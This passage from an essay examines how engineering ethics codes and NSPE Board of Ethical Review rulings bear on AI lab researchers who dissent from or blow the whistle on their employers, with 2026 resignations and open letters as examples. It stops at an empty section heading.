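# What professional engineering ethics implies for AI researchers who dissent from their employer

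## Engineering codes, engineering licences and dissent inside AI labs

Engineering ethics covers what engineers owe the public, their employers and one another. Engineering societies wrote much of it into codes during the twentieth century. The best-known provision in those codes puts public safety first. It requires engineers who believe an employer's decision endangers people to tell the employer, and they may have to tell someone outside as well. Civil and aerospace engineers have argued over that duty for decades. A similar argument is now taking place inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, where some researchers believe their employers are risking other people's lives. Few of these researchers hold an engineering licence, and most work under confidentiality agreements that forbid them to disclose the company's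 non-public information.

Dissent here means disagreeing openly with an employer's decision on grounds of safety or conscience. Its mildest form is a memo to a manager, and its strongest is whistleblowing, in which an insider goes outside the normal chain of command to disclose a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it.

### Code, licence and company policy

Arguments about dissent at AI labs often fail to distinguish between a professional society's code, a state's rules of conduct and an employer's policy, which have different authors and bind different people.

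An engineering society's code binds its members. In the United States the usual reference text is the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary membership body. A closing note to that code makes individual members responsible for following it, whatever kind of firm they work for. The British Institution of Civil Engineers revised its code in 2026, and that code also applies to all members, whatever their grade, role or location (ICE, 2026). A society can expel a member who breaks its code, but it cannot stop that person from working.

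American states regulate engineers' conduct through licensing. Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907, and every state now has one. To become a professional engineer (PE), a candidate normally has to earn an accredited degree, complete several years of supervised work and pass two examinations. The PE may then sign and seal drawings for work such as bridges and public buildings. The licensing board that grants the licence also writes or enforces rules of conduct, and it can fine a PE or suspend or revoke the licence. These rules have the force of law for every licence holder, including those who never joined a society. Many boards' rules include a clause similar to the NSPE's on overruled judgment, though boards differ in how they use it in discipline.

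No state requires a licence to train a language model, and most American engineers never need a licence either. Most states have some form of industrial exemption, which lets employees of manufacturers and similar firms do engineering work on their employer's products without one. An engineer who designs brakes for a carmaker usually doesn't need a licence, for example, but one who offers structural designs to the public does. The usual justification for the exemption is that the company is responsible for what it sells, through product liability and safety regulation.

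A 1978 Supreme Court case shows how far a society's code and a state's rules can differ. The NSPE code then forbade competitive bidding, and the society defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that engineers who compete on price might cut corners. According to NSPE's (2026) history of its own code, the Court held that a private association may not restrain competition for such reasons and that concerns about quality should be addressed through lawful standards and regulation. NSPE deleted the clause, but state boards' own rules against bidding stayed in force, so a state could still impose a ban on its licence holders that the society could no longer impose on its members.

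An employer's policy binds employees by contract. The company writes it, can usually change it, and can dismiss or sue those who break it. Its terms may include a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even if based on public facts. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, departing employees who refused such terms risked losing their vested equity. A policy can also require employees to speak up and promise not to punish those who do. A PE who belongs to NSPE and takes a job at an AI lab is subject to all of these rules. A colleague with a doctorate in machine learning, no licence and no society membership formally answers only to the employer's policy and the general law. People disagree about whether the reasons behind the codes still apply to that colleague.

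### What the clauses require

The central provision of the NSPE code for a dissenter is clause II.1.a. When someone overrules an engineer's judgment "under circumstances that endanger life or property", the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Suppose a structural engineer calculates that a floor needs heavier beams and the client orders lighter ones. Warning the client by letter that the floor may fail meets part of the duty. The rest depends on which other authority is "appropriate", a term the code leaves undefined. The city building department is an obvious candidate for a floor, but many newer technologies have no equivalent office. The clause also sets no deadline, order of steps or required level of certainty. It applies only when the engineer has been overruled and there is a danger to life or property. An engineer who merely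 thinks that a project will not succeed falls under the milder clause III.1.b, which requires telling the employer so.

Two clauses protect the employer's secrets, but only one makes exceptions. Under II.1.c engineers may not reveal facts, data or information without the employer's consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". Since II.1.a is part of the code, an engineer who must notify an outside authority may, on a plain reading, disclose what the warning needs. Clause III.4 forbids disclosing confidential information about an employer's business affairs or technical processes and has no such exception, so read alone it would forbid a warning that II.1.a requires. It also covers former employers, so it still applies to someone who has resigned.

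Canon I.4 requires engineers to act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees". The detailed rules under the matching heading, II.4, are mostly about money: conflicts of interest, payments from two parties for the same work, gifts from outside agents, and public contracts. None of them concerns technical disagreement, though people who think dissenters should keep quiet tend to rely on the "faithful agents" phrase. The code also calls public safety "paramount", a word it does not apply to the duty to act as a faithful agent.

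Clause II.1.f requires engineers who know of an alleged violation of the code to report it to the appropriate professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities, and to cooperate with them afterwards. It covers violations by people rather than hazards. Since the code is addressed to engineers, the clause fits a colleague who seals a design without competence in the field much better than it fits a chief executive with a business degree who decides to ship early.

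Two less quoted provisions also bear on dissent. Under III.2.b, an engineer may not complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. No other provision of the code requires a dissenter to withdraw from the work. Clause II.3.b permits, but does not require, engineers to express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and are competent in the subject.

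The code of the IEEE, the international society of electrical, electronics and computing engineers, is shorter and in one respect broader. IEEE members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This duty applies even if nobody has overruled them, and "might endanger" is a low bar. The code names no recipient for the disclosure, and it has no clause on employers' confidential information that could conflict with the duty. It also commits members "to not retaliate against individuals reporting a violation". A manager who belongs to the IEEE has therefore promised not to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for such a report, but the manager's employer has made no such promise. IEEE's *Code of Ethics* of August 1990 already included the duty to disclose in nearly the same words. The current text, in the copy Idaho State University gives its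 students, incorporates revisions through June 2020.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Its principle on avoiding harm requires members to report signs of risk in a system and says that whistleblowing may become necessary if leaders do not act. It also tells members to assess the situation first, because careless reporting can itself do harm. The code's confidentiality principle makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, but even then limits disclosure to appropriate authorities. The software engineering code that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved in 1999 states the duty to report more directly. Clause 1.04 requires software engineers to disclose to "appropriate persons or authorities" any actual or potential danger that they reasonably believe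 their software poses to users, the public or the environment. The words "reasonably believe" set a standard of evidence, which the NSPE and IEEE clauses lack. The 1999 code protects an employer's confidences only so far as confidentiality is consistent with the public interest and the law.

### How the duty entered the codes

The NSPE code developed in stages. A magazine, *The American Engineer*, printed a suggested code in May 1935, though it is unclear whether anyone adopted it. In 1946 the NSPE board approved the Canons of Ethics for Engineers, which a joint committee of several engineering bodies had prepared. Fifteen rules of conduct followed in 1952 and a longer set in 1957. In July 1964 NSPE replaced the canons and rules with a single code. The society set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to apply the code to anonymised cases. The board's opinions are advisory and carry no penalties,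 but they are the closest thing American engineering ethics has to case law.

The duty to warn became stricter over time. The canons required "due regard" for the life and health of the public, but an engineer whose judgment was overruled by a non-technical superior had only to explain the likely consequences to that superior. The 1964 code kept that rule and also required engineers to notify the proper authority of dangerous conditions they observed. Today's II.1.a combines the two rules by requiring engineers who are overruled, where life or property is in danger, to notify both their employer and the outside authority.

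The current version of the NSPE code dates from July 2019. Most of the amendments dealt with matters other than dissent, such as advertising, continuing education, sustainable development and, in 2019, respectful treatment of others. But until 2001 the code contained a provision against strikes, so for decades NSPE treated one kind of collective protest by engineers as a breach of ethics.

In Britain, the Engineering Council regulates the profession and licenses some professional institutions to assess engineers for a national register. In February 2026, it and the Royal Academy of Engineering reissued their *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026), first published in 2005. Under the statement, engineering professionals, including technicians, students and managers, are to "report malpractice and irresponsible or unsafe practice, whether within the workplace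 or outside" and, whatever their rank, to foster a culture in which people can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. A new fifth principle, on responsibility for the future, names artificial intelligence among the technologies whose risks engineers must consider fully and calls for proportionate precaution where harm could be serious or irreversible.

Under the statement, engineers should also respect confidentiality, but it does not specify which duty takes priority when the two conflict. Its closing passage describes the principles as an aid to judgment and "not rules". Their binding force comes from the codes of conduct that individual institutions set for their members. The Engineering Council (2026) said when it announced the update that the principles form the core of these codes.

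### Dissent at the labs in 2026

Researchers at AI labs have dissented in several ways this year, few of which resemble the formal notice described in II.1.a. Objections raised inside a company seldom become public, so the public record overrepresents people who left or signed something.

- On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned and published the farewell letter on X, the social network. The letter spoke of a world "in peril" from a whole series of connected crises, AI and bioweapons among them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. It also described constant pressure on the team "to set aside what matters most", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026).
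- On the same day Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years as a researcher there, and within days explained why in an op-ed for *The New York Times*. Her complaint was the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT. She did not object to advertisements as such, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) made clear, but doubted that the company still wanted to tackle the larger problems that AI poses for society.
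- By 27 February more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal to let its technology serve domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The count later neared a thousand, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.
- In late July staff across the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. A copy of the list made on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names. It counts as dissent only in part. Senior executives signed it, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,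 told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- On 8 September, by the Associated Press account in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI before and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Two serving Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then backed parts of his case in public under their own names, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.
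- At the start of October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.
- On 25 November an anonymous briefing reached print. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions for an account of what some staff there believe about handing authority to AI, and mentioned employees at top AI companies who consider certain models too powerful ever to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human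 control over to AI*, reported.

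## The view that an overruled AI researcher must report the danger

Read literally, clause II.1.a would require an overruled AI researcher who sees a danger to life to report it to an authority outside the company. The argument for holding AI staff to that rule starts from the limits on what outsiders can see.

Baase, in a textbook on computing ethics, points out that most people affected by a professional's work do not understand it and cannot easily judge its safety, and concludes that the professional has special responsibilities towards them. This is as true of people who use a chatbot as of people who drive over a bridge. AI companies' secrecy makes their work even harder to judge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review requested by California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed whistleblower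 protections among the main instruments for reducing it. A researcher who runs a company's tests has seen unpublished results that independent experts cannot see, even though those experts might recognise a danger from them.

Employees owe their employer loyalty and discretion, but NSPE's Board of Ethical Review held in *City Engineer* (1988) that where loyalty conflicts with protecting the public, "the latter must be viewed as the higher obligation". When a manager goes ahead despite a researcher's warning, the company knows about the danger but the people at risk do not. Further silence protects only the company, so the researcher has to take the warning to someone who can act on it.

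The argument does not depend on a licence. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, described the codes as moral rules that the societies seldom enforce. They held that the codes get their authority from a contract among professionals who want to serve the same ideal together, such as making safe and useful things. Michael Davis, a philosopher, argues elsewhere that engineers are bound by the code even if they never promised to follow it, because they committed themselves when they claimed to be engineers. An essay in the Online Ethics Center, a library of teaching material, likens the obligations of computing professionals to those of civil engineers. An AI researcher who has never claimed to be any kind of engineer can avoid Davis's argument. Baase's is harder to avoid because it depends on what the researcher knows rather than on a job title.

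### What the Board of Ethical Review has ruled

In Case 65-12, the oldest of the supporting opinions, Company A designed some factory machinery and gave the plans to Company B to build. Company B's engineers believed the plans contained miscalculations and concluded that the machine might endanger the lives of people near it. Their managers relayed the warning, Company A replied that the design was safe, and the managers ordered the engineers to proceed. NSPE's board ruled that the engineers should refuse to take part in production as long as they believed the machine was unsafe.

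The board reached this conclusion by reading the code broadly. The clause then in force, the forerunner of today's III.2.b, forbade engineers to complete, sign or seal unsafe plans, and Company B had not asked its engineers to sign or seal anything. The board called the literal interpretation "too narrow a reading of the Code" and took the clause to cover any participation in dangerous engineering work. That reading makes the codes easier to apply to AI, where nobody seals a model before its release. The board also considered the dispute an honest disagreement between two groups of engineers and advised them to submit it to an impartial body of experts, such as a technical society. It found the risk of losing one's job "subordinate to the requirements of the Code". In 1988 the board described its ruling more mildly, recalling that it had found the engineers "ethically justified in refusing",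 which makes refusal permissible rather than required.

Case 76-4 concerns reporting rather than refusing. A state pollution authority gave a company, XYZ, 60 days to apply for a permit to discharge manufacturing waste into a body of water. XYZ hired a consulting engineer, Doe, to study the discharge and write a detailed report. Doe told the company that the discharge would push the water below the legal standard and that a remedy would be very expensive. XYZ paid him in full, ended the contract and told him not to write the report. He later learned that the authority had called a public hearing, at which XYZ had presented data to show that it met the standard. In NSPE's *Knowledge of Information Damaging to Client's Interest* (1976), the board ruled that Doe had to tell the authority what he had found. It read "plans and specifications" to include every kind of engineering work product,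 and said it had never before had occasion to interpret the clause, apparently overlooking Case 65-12.

The board thought Doe could warn the authority without breaching his duty to keep his client's secrets, because the warning would reveal no technical processes or business affairs. That is a narrow reading of "business affairs". The board could also establish the danger easily, because it presumed that breaching the legal minimum harms public health. An AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous will often have no legal minimum to point to.

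The strictest of these rulings is Case 88-6. Engineer A, a medium-sized city's public works director, saw that its sewage plant could not handle the waste from local food factories if heavy rain came during the canning season. She warned her superior, the city administrator, who replied that "we will face the problem when it comes". After she spoke privately to city council members, the administrator ordered her to discuss the matter only with him. When she went to other city officials again, he gave her responsibility for the sewage system to a technician, put her on probation and threatened to dismiss her. She took no further responsibility for the plant but kept advising the technician in secret. Storms came that winter, and the staff could see that the ponds would overflow into the river unless they released waste water into it first. State law required a report to the state water pollution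 authority.

The board found that Engineer A had not met her obligations by informing the administrator and some council members. She should have gone "considerably farther" and reported to the state, since she knew or should have known that the city's own officials were not the proper authority. The board said her inaction appeared to make her an "accessory" to their actions. It could not say exactly when she should have reported, but it suggested the point at which she was reasonably certain that neither the administrator nor the council would act and judged that a probable danger existed. In Case 82-5, where an engineer disagreed with his employer over a subcontractor's work and public safety was not directly involved, the board had found only a right to report. It now said that this right becomes an obligation when the public is in danger.

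The case applies less directly to AI researchers for two reasons. The board thought the duty especially clear because Engineer A was a public servant, and staff at AI labs are not. The clause it applied was also broader. In 1988 it covered danger to the public's safety, health, property or welfare, while II.1.a now covers circumstances that endanger life or property. The old wording would better fit a researcher's concern about a chatbot's effect on its users' judgment or on elections.

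In a later opinion, NSPE's board considered the case of an engineer who had worked for many years in quality control at Boilco, a boiler manufacturer. Boilco switched to a cheaper foreign supplier of valves and electric switches, and he rejected the first shipment because his tests showed that the new parts were inferior and could be unsafe. His supervisor, who was also a PE, overruled him. The engineer went to senior management, the supervisor fired him for insubordination, and he then contacted a federal agency. The board held that his report was justified, because he had first made a good-faith effort to use the company's internal channels, and that the supervisor had acted unethically in firing him. It based the first finding on II.1.f, the clause on reporting violations of the code, rather than on II.1.a. The supervisor's own PE licence may explain that choice, though the board did not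 give it as a reason. On the report, the board decided only whether it was ethical, so the opinion supports an engineer who warns an outside agency but does not show that he had to.

Another case before NSPE's board is closer to an AI lab's situation because, unlike the earlier ones, it involved a novel consumer product for which neither government nor industry had written specific standards. The product had passed the company's usual safety tests, but an engineer noticed inconsistent performance and asked for more testing. The company declined because of the cost and delay, and the engineer later resigned. A year afterwards, a government agency announced a hearing on safety standards for such products. The board thought the company's refusal was not unreasonable, given the lack of standards, and that the engineer's worry was too general to count as a clear safety concern. It said the engineer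 could testify, subject to conditions about competence, truthfulness and confidentiality. But if the engineer believed in good faith that the products raised safety concerns, it said, the engineer should tell the appropriate agency. So the board expects some report even where no specific standard exists. It also admitted that it had no "black and white standard" for such cases.

### David Parnas and the missile-defence panel

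The closest early parallel in computing involved a defence contract in 1985. In May of that year, the Pentagon office in charge of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space, invited David Parnas to join an advisory panel. The panel was to recommend research on the computing that such a system would need, and Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that its members received $1,000 a day. Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, had advised the US Navy since 1971 and had led a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon-delivery software of a fighter jet.

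Parnas resigned on 28 June. With his letter he sent eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software, and *Communications of the ACM* published his case that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He told the Los Angeles Times that the central problem was testing (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). He said he was willing to stake his professional reputation on the project's failure. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that by early December he was repeating the warning to a congressional committee.

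Parnas presented all this as a matter of professional responsibility. A Stanford University teaching page summarises his later account as three guidelines: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore ethical standards, and must make sure that they are solving a real problem and not merely pleasing their superiors. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said that some scientists had defended the programme to him with the words "but it is good for my laboratory", even though they knew the system Reagan had described was not real. He objected to the wasted money, and he also thought the technology would provoke counter-measures and more nuclear weapons.

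Others disputed his judgment. In a letter drafted that July, John McCarthy (1985), the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote that scientists who claimed reliable SDI software was impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme. Two years later, Cohen and Parnas (1987) set out opposing positions on professional responsibility in *SDI*. The dispute exposes a weakness in any duty that depends on the dissenter's own judgment, because such a duty also applies to engineers who are mistaken. The best answer in the board's opinions is the advice in Case 65-12 to consult impartial experts, but a researcher facing a release date may not have time to do so.

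Parnas also had advantages that an AI researcher usually lacks. He had a university post to return to. He could argue from general facts about software, though McCarthy faulted the critics for doing so. The most persuasive evidence of danger in an AI model, by contrast, is likely to be the company's own test results. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts immediately and was surprised when he did not. His curriculum vitae lists the Norbert Wiener Award for Professional and Social Responsibility, which he received in 1987.

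### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

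Its opening would serve as a premise for the engineering argument. The companies, the signatories wrote, hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee them effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", and ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they concentrate on illegal conduct, while many of the risks are not yet regulated. The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles:

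1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
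4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. Staff should use an adequate anonymous process first where one exists, but remain free to go public where none does.

All of these commitments fall on the company, and none obliges an employee to say anything. The letter doesn't mention a professional code. A researcher who saw a grave danger and kept quiet would not have violated its principles, but the board in Case 88-6 called an engineer in roughly that position an accessory, even though she had spoken up several times. The letter's fourth principle, however, goes further than the codes, because it would protect people who make confidential information public. Under II.1.a, an engineer notifies an employer and an "appropriate" authority.

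It makes sense that the signatories claimed a right rather than a duty. They wanted employers to stop threatening people, and employers would have been unlikely to sign a letter saying that staff were obliged to break their contracts. Someone who believes in the duty can still welcome the letter, because staff would risk much less by reporting a danger at a company that kept all four promises.

### Whether the duty asks for heroism

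Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that organisations demote, bully and fire whistleblowers and that some go to prison, and asks whether disclosure is therefore better seen as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. We don't blame everyone who stays outside a burning building, though we admire people who run in. If reporting an employer is like that, the codes are unfair to require it.

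The Board of Ethical Review acknowledged in Case 88-6 that an engineer who blows the whistle will in many instances lose their job, which it called a "sobering fact". It held to its ruling on the ground that any other would abandon the code. This argument is weak, since the objector's complaint is that the code requires too much. The board's remark that an engineer who compromises public safety damages all engineers supports a better argument. If codes are contracts among professionals, as Luegenbiehl and Davis held, those who refuse unsafe work need some assurance that a colleague won't take it over. AI researchers have little assurance of that kind at present, so the same duty requires a greater sacrifice from each of them and achieves less.

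Another reply narrows the duty so that it no longer seems heroic. On the theory associated with the business ethicist Richard De George, an employee who meets certain conditions may disclose a danger, but has a duty to do so only if two further conditions are met. According to an article on LLRX, a legal research site, the employee must also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring the change that prevents the harm. Someone who meets every condition and keeps silent fails at what the article calls "minimally decent Samaritanism". The standard is plausible, but few AI researchers would meet it. Their evidence about future systems is often a forecast, and if no regulator has the power to stop a release, they may have little reason to expect disclosure to prevent the harm.

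Davis rejects this approach. In the abstract of *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he complains of "a flood of exceptions" to the standard theory. Whistleblowers often bear far greater burdens than a minimally decent Samaritan would have to, they frequently fail to prevent anything, and some expose wrongs that threaten no physical harm. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster, when the seven astronauts were already dead and his testimony could not save them. Davis therefore derives the obligation from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. According to CIO Wiki, he holds that employees must speak out when they believe that their firm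 is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know.

This changes the heroism objection, because a researcher who trained the model, or whose safety evaluation helped the company justify releasing it, has contributed to whatever follows, unlike someone who stays outside a burning building but did not start the fire. Most people accept that avoiding a wrong of one's own can require a sacrifice that rescuing a stranger would not. Davis also does not require the researcher to predict whether a warning will succeed, which is the condition in De George's theory that AI staff would find hardest to meet. Critics have replied that Davis misread both the standard theory and the *Challenger* case. His account also gives little guidance to a colleague who knows of the danger but never worked on the system.

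A researcher who resigns over a danger to life and tells no authority about it would probably satisfy Davis, but not the Board of Ethical Review. Davis holds that only current insiders can be whistleblowers, which excludes the eight of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories who had already left their companies. A researcher who quits also seems to have stopped contributing to the wrong. The board, however, told Doe to report after his contract had ended, and in Case 88-6 it required an engineer to report the danger as well as withdraw from the work.

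## The view that dissent stays inside the company until internal routes fail

The Board of Ethical Review has criticised engineers for going outside the company too early as well as for keeping quiet. On the view behind these criticisms, an engineer who sees a danger must tell the employer, and may have to tell more senior managers, but should approach a regulator or a journalist only after the company has had a fair chance to deal with the problem.

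Supporters of this view begin by noting that a company has to make decisions. Large projects usually go ahead over somebody's technical objection, and managers who waited until every objector agreed would finish very little. If staff took every lost argument to a regulator, managers would soon stop asking for objections and would show test results only to people who seemed unlikely to object.

A single employee may also lack relevant information. An AI evaluator, who tests models for dangerous behaviour before release, might find that a model's safeguards fail in certain conversations without knowing that another team has already built a filter for those failures. A journalist who hears only the evaluator's account is even less likely to learn about the filter.

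Premature disclosure can also do harm that a later correction can't undo. A false alarm can wreck a product and make regulators slower to believe the next warning. Even an accurate warning about AI can be dangerous, because a detailed public account of how safeguards fail helps people get around them. Fasterling and Lewis, in *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech*, argue that leaking information outside an organisation normally serves no public interest and should be a last resort. They prefer structured whistleblowing procedures, but concede that internal reporting procedures and whistleblowing laws are both unsatisfactory in some respects.

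All of this depends on managers listening. Whitbeck (2011), in *Ethics in Engineering Practice and Research*, cites research finding that employees of authoritarian, unresponsive organisations have little confidence in internal remedies and are more likely to become whistleblowers. So a company that wants staff to raise concerns internally has to give them some reason to think doing so will work.

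### What the board expects engineers to try first

NSPE's *Quality of Product* (Case 61-10, 1961) concerns the ABC Company, which was losing sales of a well-regarded product to cheaper rivals and told its engineers to redesign it at lower cost. Some of them objected that customers would keep buying the brand in the mistaken belief that its quality had not changed. The board held that this was "exclusively a matter for management determination". The engineers could give their opinions through normal channels, and they had to point out any safety hazard in the new design, but they should not question the business decision. The board reasoned that if the public was misled, it would blame the company. That reasoning works only if customers eventually notice, and chatbot users may find a decline in quality hard to detect. Still, the ruling would probably leave to management the decision to put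 advertising in ChatGPT, which Zoë Hitzig resigned over.

The engineer in NSPE Case 82-5 reviewed subcontractors' plans for a large company with defence contracts. He wrote memoranda urging his superiors to reject one subcontractor's work, which he thought would cause excessive cost and delay. They disagreed. After further memoranda they put a critical note in his personnel file, then placed him on three months' probation and warned that they would dismiss him if his performance did not improve. He kept pressing and asked for an ethical ruling. The board considered the case even though nobody's safety was at stake, reasoning that wasting public money affects public welfare. It found that he had no duty to continue his campaign or report the matter outside the company, but that he had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience".

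In a later case, an engineer at SPQ Engineering, a bridge design firm, noticed that the firm was running a drafting program on more workstations than its licence allowed. The engineer reported the firm to a hotline advertised in a technical publication. NSPE's board held that it was unethical to do so without first discussing the matter with the employer. The engineer could have explained that the firm risked damages and suggested that it consult its lawyers. The board did not tell the engineer to ignore the breach, but it was troubled by the "surreptitious" approach and wondered about the motive, given that nobody was in danger.

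Case 08-10, from 2008, is harder because babies' lives were at risk. MedTech made hospital respirators, and a colleague asked Engineer A to look at an infant model. Engineer A was experienced but not an expert on respirators. He concluded that a relief valve might be in the wrong place, so that the machine could sometimes apply dangerously high pressure to a baby's lungs. Nobody had reported an incident, and a correction would have stopped manufacturing for part of a week. He told the responsible manager, who was not an engineer. A month later he learned that nothing had changed and that hundreds of new respirators were on the market. When he pressed again, the manager said a design team was still looking into the problem. Engineer A replied that without prompt action he would have to report it to a federal agency.

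The board ruled in NSPE's *Public Welfare* that Engineer A was wrong to say this, which it regarded as a threat. He had taken no part in the design decisions and had no particular expertise in the technology, and people who presumably had that expertise were investigating. The board said he should have found out what MedTech was doing, tried other internal routes if it was doing nothing meaningful, and considered going outside only if those failed. It set out the same sequence for the engineer who wanted to testify at a product-safety hearing.

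Another engineering society had already supported the engineer in a nearly identical story. Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who chaired the IEEE's ethics committee, published a lightly fictionalised case in which an engineer called Sam Wilson finds the same fault at a company also called MedTech. In Unger's version (1999, *IEEE Cases 1999*), the valve is definitely in the wrong place, no design team is at work, and MedTech fires Wilson after he says he will have to go to the regulator. A physician notices the fault in a hospital at about the same time. An IEEE committee recommended a court brief supporting Wilson "on the principles involved", and the society's directors approved it. The real engineer was apparently Salvador Castro. *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015) lists his dispute over an infant breathing device among three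 major cases in which the IEEE supported a dismissed member.

The two societies answered different questions, since an employer can be wrong to fire someone even if that person's threat was premature. But Wilson argued in his lawsuit that his code of ethics required him to speak as he did, and the board would have rejected that argument on NSPE's version of the facts. The board's reasoning depends heavily on those facts. An AI evaluator is usually an expert on the tests in question and has taken part in the work, so the board's doubts about Engineer A's competence would matter less. The evaluator may still know little about what other teams are doing to fix the problem.

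In 2025 the board extended the sequence to Engineer T, a licensed engineer with a large social media following who did not work for the firm. Engineer T attended a public meeting about a bridge, then posted a video that called the design unsafe and mocked its designers. NSPE's *Social Media Criticism* concluded that Engineer T should have gone first to the firm and then, if it was unreceptive, to the professional or regulatory authorities. One member dissented, arguing that the code did not apply to the post and that the board would have been more lenient about a letter to a newspaper. AI researchers who post warnings on X know far more about their employers' products than Engineer T knew about the bridge, but the board held that even a true and verifiable claim would not have excused the way Engineer T made it.

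None of these rulings favours quiet evasion. In another case from 2025, a manager told an engineer to alter technical drawings that might not have belonged to the company. The engineer hid the drawings, didn't do the work, lied about it and left. NSPE's *Modifying Questionable Prints* lists both the manager's order and the engineer's conduct among the board's concerns. Managers may not punish open dissent either. NSPE's board condemned retaliation in the Boilco case, and also in an opinion that urged caution about reporting an employer when nobody faces physical harm.

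### Richard De George's conditions

De George's theory turns a similar sequence into a test. The source that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Responsible Dissent* (2015) cites for it is his essay on engineers and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Three conditions make disclosure permissible:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
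2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior and made the moral objection clear.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the company's other internal procedures. As The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* explains, this usually means taking the matter up the managerial ladder.

The permission to go public becomes a duty if the employee also has documented evidence and is likely to succeed. An employee who meets the first three conditions but lacks documents may go public but does no wrong by staying silent.

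Critics have attacked both sides of this division between permission and duty. Davis's complaint that whistleblowers often prevent nothing applies most directly to the requirement of likely success. Martin and Schinzinger, in a textbook passage quoted in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, hold that the conditions that permit an engineer to blow the whistle also oblige the engineer to do so. It is hard to see why someone who knows of a serious danger and has no internal route left should be free to do nothing. The same article gives a reason to leave the choice to the individual, citing the finding that most fired whistleblowers lose their homes.

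The order of the conditions also creates a practical problem. The company may cut off an employee's access to the files if they complain before gathering evidence, but gathering it first makes them easier to accuse of plotting against the company.

### The IEEE guidelines for dissenting engineers

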